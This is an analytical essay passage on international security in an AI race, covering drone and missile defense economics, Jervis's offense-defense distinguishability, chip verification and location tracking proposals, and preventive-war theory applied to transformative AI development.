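Jervis compared the price of a tank with that of the missiles needed to stop it, and the same comparison can be made between drones and the missiles that intercept them. The Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities cost roughly $35,000 each by public estimates, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. A defender who uses one Patriot to destroy one such drone spends more than $110 for each dollar the attacker spent. American warships in the Red Sea had a similar problem when they fired missiles costing around $2 million at cheap drones launched from Yemen.

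Ukraine has since made defense cheaper with small interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in three, destroying a drone costs $9,000 on average, or about 26 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. Within a few years, the cost advantage for this type of drone shifted from the attacker to the defender. Interceptor drones don't work against ballistic missiles, which still require expensive interceptors.

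Cheap interception does not stop everything. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones, and Ukraine reported stopping 747. That is 92 percent, but 63 others were not stopped. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a missile defense model in which damage keeps growing with the size of the battle. If *A* missiles attack, *D* interceptors share them out evenly, each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and each missile that gets through hits its target with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

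*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

With *Q* at 1, *P* at 0.7 and two interceptors for each missile, 9 percent of missiles get through. An attack with 100 missiles produces 9 hits and one with 1,000 produces 90, even though the defender has ten times as many interceptors against the larger attack. In this model, growth on both sides never starts to favor defense, because interceptors can miss and a defender cannot fill the sky with them.

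Swarms of defending drones might do better because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. A large enough swarm might leave no gaps in the defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and in the meantime they expect growing swarms to favor the attacker.

In the ground war in Ukraine, small drones costing a few hundred dollars can find and destroy vehicles and soldiers many miles behind the front, which makes it dangerous to gather an attacking force. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, partly because of drones and partly because mines, artillery and shortages of troops slowed both armies. The evidence suggests that between states, drones have made it harder to take land and cheaper to damage fixed targets. A data center is a fixed target worth billions of dollars, so neither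 a project to secure humanity nor its rivals could assume that distance alone would protect their computers.

Drones now let small groups buy a kind of air power that only states used to have. A group could use them to close an airport or kill people at a public event, but it would need factories and supply lines to sustain attacks on the scale that Ukraine has endured. Drones don't replicate as pathogens do, so the damage stays roughly in proportion to what the group can buy. They are therefore a serious policing problem, but a weaker reason than pathogens for monitoring everyone on earth.

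### Evidence that would change these estimates

For software, the most useful figure would be the share of newly discovered flaws that users have patched within, say, a month. A steady rise past one half would suggest that better AI tools were starting to favor defenders, as would everyday use of verified libraries on x86 machines. The estimate should move toward attack if people use AI to write code faster than anyone can check it, or if downloadable models match the best closed ones before weaker organizations improve their defenses.

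For biology, trials comparing novices' laboratory work with and without AI help would be more informative than written tests. Large gains from AI help would favor attack. Full stockpiles of good masks, cleaner air in most public buildings and a detection system that found ordinary outbreaks weeks earlier than hospitals would favor defense. So would a vaccine that went from genetic sequence to mass production in 100 days, though it would help much less if the next pathogen spread as fast as measles.

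For drones, analysts should track the cost of each successful interception and the share of drones that get through as attacks grow. If the share stays constant, the missile model fits and larger attacks will do more damage. If it falls, defenders are beginning to close the gaps. Drones that can find their targets without a radio link would help attackers because jamming would no longer stop them. A reliable laser weapon that cost a few dollars a shot would help defenders.

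## Checking whether protection can be told apart from preparation for domination

Even when defense has a strong advantage, part of the security dilemma remains if the forces that protect a country can also attack its neighbors. Distinguishability is how well others can tell forces and policies that protect from those that could be used to attack. When the difference is clear, a government can make itself safer without making others less safe. Jervis therefore held that a clear difference nearly eliminates the dilemma, while a defensive advantage only eases it.

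When defenses can be told apart from attacking forces, a government can protect itself without threatening its neighbor, even where attack has the advantage. Suppose it needs $2 of fixed defenses, which cannot attack anyone, to offset each $1 of attacking forces. If it spends $20 billion on them, its neighbor has no military reason to respond. In the arms race arithmetic, *k* is zero and the race stops after one purchase. If the neighbor then buys $5 billion of attacking forces anyway, the government is still safe, because it needs only $10 billion of defenses. Against $50 billion of attacking forces, it would need $100 billion. If it couldn't afford that, it might buy attacking forces itself, so being able to tell the two apart does not remove the danger of conquest.

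A clear difference between offensive and defensive forces also helps security seekers recognize one another by what they buy, and gives them warning when someone starts to build offensive forces. They can then agree to ban the weapons that make attacks succeed, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933. The warning is useful only if an aggressor needs more time to build its forces than others need to respond.

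### Four possible worlds

Jervis combined distinguishability with the offense–defense balance to describe four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell protective forces from attacking ones** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers arm as aggressors do, and in a crisis they may feel they have to strike first. | The dilemma remains but is milder. Security seekers can often keep smaller forces than their rivals and wait before reacting. |
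| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but conquest is possible. Security seekers can buy protective forces, watch for attacking ones and act on the warning. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no need of attacking forces, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, at least in its leaders' minds. Most of history belongs in the top right-hand cell, because governments usually backed their fortresses with armies that could also attack. In that cell, the amount a government spends on weapons can be better evidence of its intentions than the kind it buys. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra arms were for. Chamberlain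 was right about Hitler, but a badly frightened government might also buy more arms than it needs.

Montgomery doubts that a defensive advantage makes good motives easier to prove. He thinks a government can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. But proof is less urgent in the "doubly stable" world, where the forces differ and defense has the advantage, because a neighbor can't invade with a fortress.

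### Missiles on land and at sea

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of attack and defense. When neither side can protect its cities, fear of retaliation restrains both. A missile useful only for retaliation is then defensive, while a shield over one side's cities is offensive, because it would free that side to attack.

Land-based missiles can retaliate against cities, but they can also destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack. Each side's additions therefore make the other less safe. Jervis argued in 1978 that missiles on submarines were different because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and could not find the other side's submarines. Both sides could build as many as they liked without endangering each other's ability to retaliate. Only anti-submarine forces could threaten that ability, so a government with no wish to strike first could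 show it by doing without them.

A navy may study anti-submarine warfare to learn whether its own submarines are safe, or may need it to protect cargo ships. Jervis thought the United States could design a force to guard the sea lanes that did not threaten Soviet missile submarines, though this would be difficult. He also conceded that the distinction fails if governments believe that having more missiles brings political gains, or that they can fight a limited nuclear war, because they would then want the same missiles for protection as for pressuring others.

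Better missile guidance has since weakened his example. The American Trident II missile, in service since 1990, is accurate enough to destroy missile silos, yet a submarine carrying it looks much like one carrying older missiles. Developers could change an AI system's purpose even less visibly, because they can retrain it without altering the building it runs in.

### Weapons for defenders and shields for aggressors

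Defenders often need weapons that can attack. A country that has lost territory must drive the invader out, and may have to fight on the invader's land to end the war. Aggressors also need protection. Jervis cites a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister, reported by Churchill. The minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, central European countries would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles similarly made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. Outsiders might therefore wonder what a project that had secured its own networks and data centers intended to do with that protection.

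The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga concluded that any weapon looks offensive to the person it points at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if others are hard to classify. Jervis agreed with Simon, and his discussion of tanks suggests that a weapon is more likely to be for attack if its owner would want it even when nobody else had one. France in 1940 would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, but Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any.

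A project to secure humanity does badly on this test. It would want the power to destroy an illegal data center even if every other government had disarmed, just as a police force wants weapons in a town where nobody else carries them. An aggressor would want the same power, so to tell the two apart, outsiders would have to look at who controls the force and how quickly it could act.

Shared control of a strike force may reassure outsiders somewhat. Jervis observed that a single dominant nation has waged most of the major campaigns of expansion, while coalitions of rough equals usually defend the status quo because they would quarrel over any gains. A force that needed the approval of several equal members before it could strike would be less alarming than one under a single president, although the members might readily agree to use it against an outsider they all disliked.

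### The dead zone and the proposed cartel

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so an inspector would need to examine algorithms, training data and plans for use to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that inspection would expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Governments therefore prefer to compete, even when they would all gain from restraint.

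Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrower range of uses. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a power plant without learning much about the host country's army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject a similar agency for AI models.

They also expect AI to make this distinction harder to draw for other weapons. Armies could convert a civilian drone network to military use in hours instead of months, which would remove most of the warning that Jervis counted on. A warship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so it could pass for a cargo vessel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but that neither side explained how this would work. An inspector can't tell by looking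 at a drone whether its software waits for a human's approval.

When military and civilian technologies are similar, policy can sometimes make them distinguishable by changing how they are deployed. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. Observers could then use satellites to tell the missiles from the space rockets.

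Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to form what they call a cartel and create such differences deliberately. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and require it to give reasons that people can check. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry similarly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

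A watermark identifies only the systems that their owners admit are military. A government could cheat by running an unmarked copy on civilian machines, and auditors looking for it would run into the secrecy problem again. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if a secret lead could not last long, cheating brought limited gains, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. A technology that offered a decisive advantage would not meet the first two conditions. The cartel would also set stricter rules for outsiders than for members, and an excluded government could easily see those rules as the domination it feared.

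### What each part of the project could do

Outsiders will judge a project to secure humanity largely by its most threatening part, because its harmless parts don't make a strike force any less dangerous.

| Component | Use for protection | Use for domination or attack | How well outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Find an unfamiliar pathogen early | Collect genetic data on foreign populations, or warn only friendly countries of an outbreak | Well, if every country gets the data at the same time |
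| Hardened software | Remove flaws before attackers use them | Shield the owner's networks while it attacks others, and keep newly found flaws as weapons | Well for published fixes and proofs, badly for flaws the owner keeps secret |
| Global monitoring | Find secret weapons laboratories and dangerous AI training | Track dissidents, steal industrial secrets and choose military targets | Badly, since the same records serve both purposes |
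| Control of computing power | Stop dangerous training runs | Keep rivals weak, or shut down their economies in a crisis | Badly if one party controls access, better if several must agree |
| Sabotage or strike forces | Stop a laboratory whose owners refuse to stop | Disarm a rival or destroy its government | Hardly at all |

The protective parts at the top of the table are the easiest to make harmless. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, notes that many measures that make a country's AI more resilient threaten others little or not at all. He thinks the ability to trace an attack to its source is desirable without qualification. But protective measures are harmless only if their owner shares the benefits. If a project searched the world's software for flaws and published fixes for only half of them, other governments would have to assume that it was saving the other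 flaws for attacks.

Better design could improve the monitoring and control of chips more than the other parts. Military experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars classed weapons that could not move under their own power as defensive. A cut-off switch inside a data center is similar because it can stop that data center but not a ministry across town. The host country could guard the switch and see who used it, but would still be exposed if its hospitals and banks depended on that data center.

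Sabotage is the hardest to make reassuring because it depends on surprise, and Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. The project could give up some surprise by keeping its strike forces far from their targets, or by requiring several weeks and the consent of several governments to assemble them. But it would then take longer to stop a real emergency, and the owners of an illegal laboratory could use the delay to move.

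### What verification could show in 2026

Verification can't remove every ambiguity in the table, but it might show that a project or its rivals were using their computers as promised. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This processor could certify how much computing the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules.

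A rival would want to know who designed the processor. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the device together, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the chip lock whenever the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). With a batch of ten, the chance is 1 percent. Sampling could therefore expose a large secret cluster, but not a thief who needed a single compromised chip to copy a powerful model.

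A device that can enforce rules can also be used as a weapon. If chips need a renewed license to keep working, whoever issues the licenses can switch off other countries' AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to reject such a concentration of power. Outsiders would probably be more willing to accept a device that only reports what a chip has done than one that can also stop the chip.

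Location checks are simpler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the United States could deploy it at a feasible cost but that it has significant shortcomings. A thief with physical access might extract the secret key that identifies a chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* avoids relying on the key by recognizing chips from quirks in their hardware, with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking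 the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more basic objection that a chip in Singapore could be serving a local business or training a model for someone in China.

Other methods try to check what the chips are doing without exposing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on a data center's outside connections that records only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Inspectors could later confirm that a declared file matched its code without reading all the traffic. This partly answers Vaynman and Volpe, who assumed that inspection must reveal a great deal. But the device would not directly prevent secret work inside the building or detect a hidden transmitter. Electricity use offers another clue, but a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*,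 2026).

None of this helps with computers that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can usually detect a data center with 10,000 H100-class chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is actively hiding them.

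One proposal would forbid training runs that use more than 10^25 operations. If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 hidden chips would reach that limit in about 29 days, and 1,000 would take about 290. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips, because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks such choke points. This is fair for software, but they give too little weight to how few places can make the hardware.

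Most of these tools are immature. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that inspections, cloud companies' records and export controls are ready to use. The ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and proof of how a model was trained, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which may be after the first transformative AI.

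In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They thought the necessary tools were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Pilots have since begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own trial on one rack of chips, though a large data center has thousands. It also describes a trial by Lucid Computing in which a government-funded team attacks the system and publishes the failures. American and Chinese researchers are also working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

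Better tools could give rivals good evidence about how much computing a project does and whether it follows agreed training rules. They would provide much less evidence about how the project will use the finished model, since the same model may be able to design a vaccine and plan an air campaign.

### Signs of a wrong judgment

A project's leaders may believe a component is plainly protective when outsiders cannot see it that way. If outsiders move data centers underground or pay far more to make their own chips soon after the project gains a new power, they probably see that power as a threat. Leaders can find out earlier whether it looks threatening by asking their own officers how they would use the component against a rival. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan complained that the fleet ratio the United States wanted would let the Americans attack Japan, and Jervis notes that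 American naval officers agreed.

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and trust defenses that are really the first stage of an attack. One sign of this is capacity that the protective purpose doesn't need. In 1906, Britain dismissed a Russian protest about British activities in part of Persia by replying that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India or threaten to. For a project to secure humanity, similar evidence would be a disease-detection program that collected the names of political opponents, or a strike force with far more weapons than it needed to hit illegal data centers.

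Outsiders could also propose a change that would make the component useless for attack but barely weaken its protection, such as publishing every software flaw once a fix was ready. The builders might refuse because they distrusted the outsiders or feared a leak, so a refusal would not prove that they wanted to dominate. But if they refused several such changes and could not say how each would weaken protection, outsiders would have good reason to stop treating the component as defensive.

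## Estimating the pressure to strike before power shifts

Outsiders who can tolerate the power that a project to secure humanity has today may still attack it because of the power it will have in five years. If the project is growing much faster than they are, they have to decide whether to fight now or bargain later from a weaker position.

A government starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and makes a preemptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to attack. Israel struck preemptively in June 1967, when it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since an Iraqi bomb was years away and no attack was coming.

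Remedies for preemption do little against preventive war. Pulling troops back from a border can calm a government that fears an imminent attack, but a government considering preventive war already knows that no attack is imminent. Preemption is also rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the 1967 war. Preventive wars are harder to count because prevention, which Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treats as a motive, can operate alongside other motives in the same war.

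In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera calls a fading chance to attack a "window of opportunity" and a growing exposure to attack a "window of vulnerability." Japan faced both in 1941. The US Congress had approved a 70 percent expansion of the navy in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. Japan could hope to win battles in the Pacific only if it fought soon. Van Evera adds that windows damage diplomacy before any attack, because a government that must strike by a certain date cannot wait for slow negotiations.

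### Why a rising side can't just promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why governments sometimes fail to reach it. They may hide their strength to get better terms, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself not to use power it will have later.

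Suppose a declining government and a rising one dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The declining side would win a war now with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. After power shifts, it would win with probability only 0.2, and fighting would be worth 0.1. The rising side could then offer 0.1 of the prize, and the declining side would have no reason to refuse.

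To keep the peace until the shift, the rising side can offer at most the whole prize. If the time before the shift carries 30 percent of the weight in the declining side's calculations, waiting is worth at most

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

The declining side therefore fights. If its later chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting would be worth up to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the declining side would not fight.

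The war leaves the rising side with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so both sides would do better with a permanent 60–40 split. The rising side would gladly promise such a split, but once it is stronger it can demand a new one. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight even if it expects no future attack, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. A project's sincere promise never to attack anyone would not remove that fear.

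The 30 percent weight corresponds to about seven years for a government that values each year 5 percent less than the one before.

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Declining side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.37 | Fights |
| Later chance of winning is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Waits |
| Later chance is 0.5, but the shift comes in two years | 0.50 | 0.46 | Fights |
| War costs each side 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Waits |
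| Something guarantees it 0.3 of the prize after the shift | 0.50 | 0.51 | Waits |

A modest shift in power can therefore be enough to cause war if it comes soon, and even a large shift may not cause war if fighting would be very destructive. The guarantee in the last row can prevent war with any share above about 0.29, even if it is less than an equal share, provided the declining side believes it will get it.

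Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different explanations for war. Gradual change is much safer. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 percent, by two percentage points a year over twenty years. The rising side can keep the peace in the first year by conceding 88 percent of that year's benefits from the disputed prize, and it can make similar deals in later years. But if the chance falls by three percentage points a year, even conceding all of the first year's benefits is not enough.

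### The American debate of 1945–1954

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified records to show how seriously American officials took the idea that they should act before their advantage disappeared.

Some American officials advocated preventive war in public. In a speech in August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The following week the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week. NSC 68, the 1950 policy review that called for rapid rearmament, considered preventive war and rejected it.

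The United States considered preventive war again under Eisenhower. In a September 1953 memorandum, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. In 1954, a military study group raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became too great. By the end of that year, Eisenhower had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

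Moral objections influenced this outcome, but officials also doubted that an attack would achieve enough. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, concluded that the planned atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously impair its army's ability to advance into Western Europe. In terms of the worked example, the United States was less likely to win, and would lose more in a war, than its atomic monopoly suggested.

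Trachtenberg also found that changes in the balance affected American policy short of war. Officials were cautious in Korea in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought the United States was dangerously weak, and became more willing to escalate after rearmament took effect. A rival that decides against preventive war may still take more risks in a crisis because it expects to be weaker in the next one.

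American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that planned to wait until just before the expected date to decide whether to strike would have been about four years too late.

This is probably the closest precedent for a country that is first to develop transformative AI and knows others will follow. The United States did not attack, which is reassuring, but it might have done so under a different president or with a more promising plan of attack.

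### How often decline leads to war

Dale Copeland makes the strongest historical case for preventive motives in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that great wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. His cases run from Sparta's war with Athens to the two world wars, and include Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growth. He extends the argument to crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power suddenly worsen.

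Copeland's focus on major wars and severe crises makes it hard to tell how often states decline peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, and the Soviet Union gave up its hold on Eastern Europe in 1989. Decline can also be a better explanation of when a government attacks than of what it wants. Hitler wrote in the 1920s about conquering land in the east, long before he worried about the pace of Soviet rearmament.

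Statistical tests have given mixed results. In 2003, Douglas Lemke found little support for a preventive motive. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), tried to estimate the shifts in power that governments could have expected at the time, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. Their approach fits the theory better, because a preventive attacker responds to a forecast. But a forecast built from later data sets may differ from what leaders actually expected.

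Attacks on nuclear programs are a narrower test of whether states strike before power shifts. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) found that between 1941 and 2000, governments were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if they had already fought that state, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. An expected shift in power is therefore more dangerous between governments that are already hostile.

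### Hidden arming

In the worked example, the shift just happens, as population growth does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military programs that a government chooses to start. If others could see the decision perfectly, they could threaten to attack before the program finished, and the government would not begin it. The danger comes from programs that others might not detect in time, because a government may be tempted to arm in secret and its rivals may attack on suspicion.

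Say a government thinks peace is worth 0.6 if its rival is not secretly arming and 0.37 if it is. Fighting now is worth 0.5, as before. The government does better by attacking when its suspicion exceeds

(0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.37) ≈ 43 percent.

If it loses 0.05 from war instead of 0.1, this threshold falls to about 26 percent. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely governments are to launch them against states that aren't arming. They illustrate this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear weapons program.

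An attack may also create the program it was meant to stop. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli raid led Iraq to begin a determined and secret effort to build nuclear weapons. AI developers could likewise respond to a strike on one data center by dispersing and hiding their work, leaving the attacker less certain than before.

### Who might attack over AI

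Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war over AGI, and used three scenarios to explore how it might happen. They concluded that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks more broadly.

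The worked example suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous than a country that is behind. A country that already has AGI might win a war now with probability 0.9, but with probability only 0.5 once its rival catches up. With the same costs and timing as before, fighting is worth 0.8 to it and waiting at most 0.58. A country that is behind might have a 0.4 chance of winning and face a cost of 0.2, so fighting is worth only 0.2 to it. Even if it expects to get nothing after the shift, waiting can be worth up to 0.3.

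A project to secure humanity could itself be the most likely preventive attacker, which should worry its leaders. If it developed advanced AI first, it might describe attacks on other countries' laboratories as enforcing safety rules. Some of those attacks might prevent real disasters, but each would also preserve the project's monopoly. Neither outsiders nor the project's own leaders could easily separate the two motives.

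In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that AI can cause such a conflict only if leaders first become more interested in using force and then decide that force is a good idea despite its risks. At both stages, what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do.

Mueller also considers attacks well short of war, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. Unlike an invasion, some of these may expose the attacker to only small losses, so a low chance of success need not deter it. If an attacker would lose 0.005 by attempting an operation and gain 0.1 if it slowed a rival, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 5 percent, unless retaliation adds to the losses. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war is therefore compatible with a much higher risk of covert attacks, and proposals for deterrence by sabotage would make such attacks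 systematic. A covert attack that the victim traced could still lead to a larger war.

China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests it could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal what it could, and then try to put the technology to better use. It would then want to spy on American laboratories and would have no reason to destroy them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

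### Reasons for doubt

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) present the case against preventive war fairly, although they think an AI race would be extremely dangerous. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's program. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

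The argument about science fiction is getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins. A leader can believe that without expecting a machine that could disarm a nuclear power, but if progress stays fast, the first belief could easily lead to the second. A better reason for doubt is that an AI program is hard to eliminate. An attacker would have to destroy or disable enough data centers to matter, and the developers might have copies of their models elsewhere.

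Rendall and colleagues think two things could overcome these doubts. A government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself and might soon provide a decisive advantage. An AI race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute. A Chinese attack on Taiwan might have several motives, so AI could increase the danger without being the main cause.

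### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the same RAND volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast progress toward AGI should be. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals have or how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake, so she thinks quick progress would be safer, provided governments could follow it through published tests and evidence of how much computing each developer used.

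Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. Developers in a hurry neglect safety and security, and governments have no time to learn how to manage the new technology. The superpowers spent years working out ideas such as mutual deterrence, and built up habits of military contact along the way. Brundage expects that AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, so that a government might think it had almost no time left to act. (Brundage calls the resulting war "preemptive," although the attacker in this scenario is trying to stop a future threat.)

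Brundage has the better argument if information stays as poor as it is now. In the worked example, bringing a modest shift in power forward from seven years to two was enough to make the declining side fight. Kreps is right that better information would help, as Debs and Monteiro's model also suggests, but a fast race gives developers more reason to keep secrets. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress in 2026 makes that estimate look too long, so the period of uncertainty may be shorter than Kreps feared, whether or not anyone chooses to race.

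### Evidence on the pace of progress

The most detailed public evidence of how quickly AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, a leading developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the assessment as an 11-week study of internal performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, along with about 15 interviews.

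METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times the earlier pace, and different ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Progress on well-defined tasks may also be a poor predictor of progress on messier work.

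Even a constant speedup could widen a lead considerably. Suppose one developer starts half a year ahead and its rival continues at the old pace. The table gives the lead in years of progress at that pace.

| Leader's speed compared with the old pace | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 0.9 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 years |
| 2.9 times | 2.4 years |

If the rival doubles its speed too, the lead stays at half a year of progress at the old speed, which the rival can now cover in three months. Leaked methods and published research could therefore keep a fast race close. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers, and think even a temporary leader would be unsure how long its lead would last.

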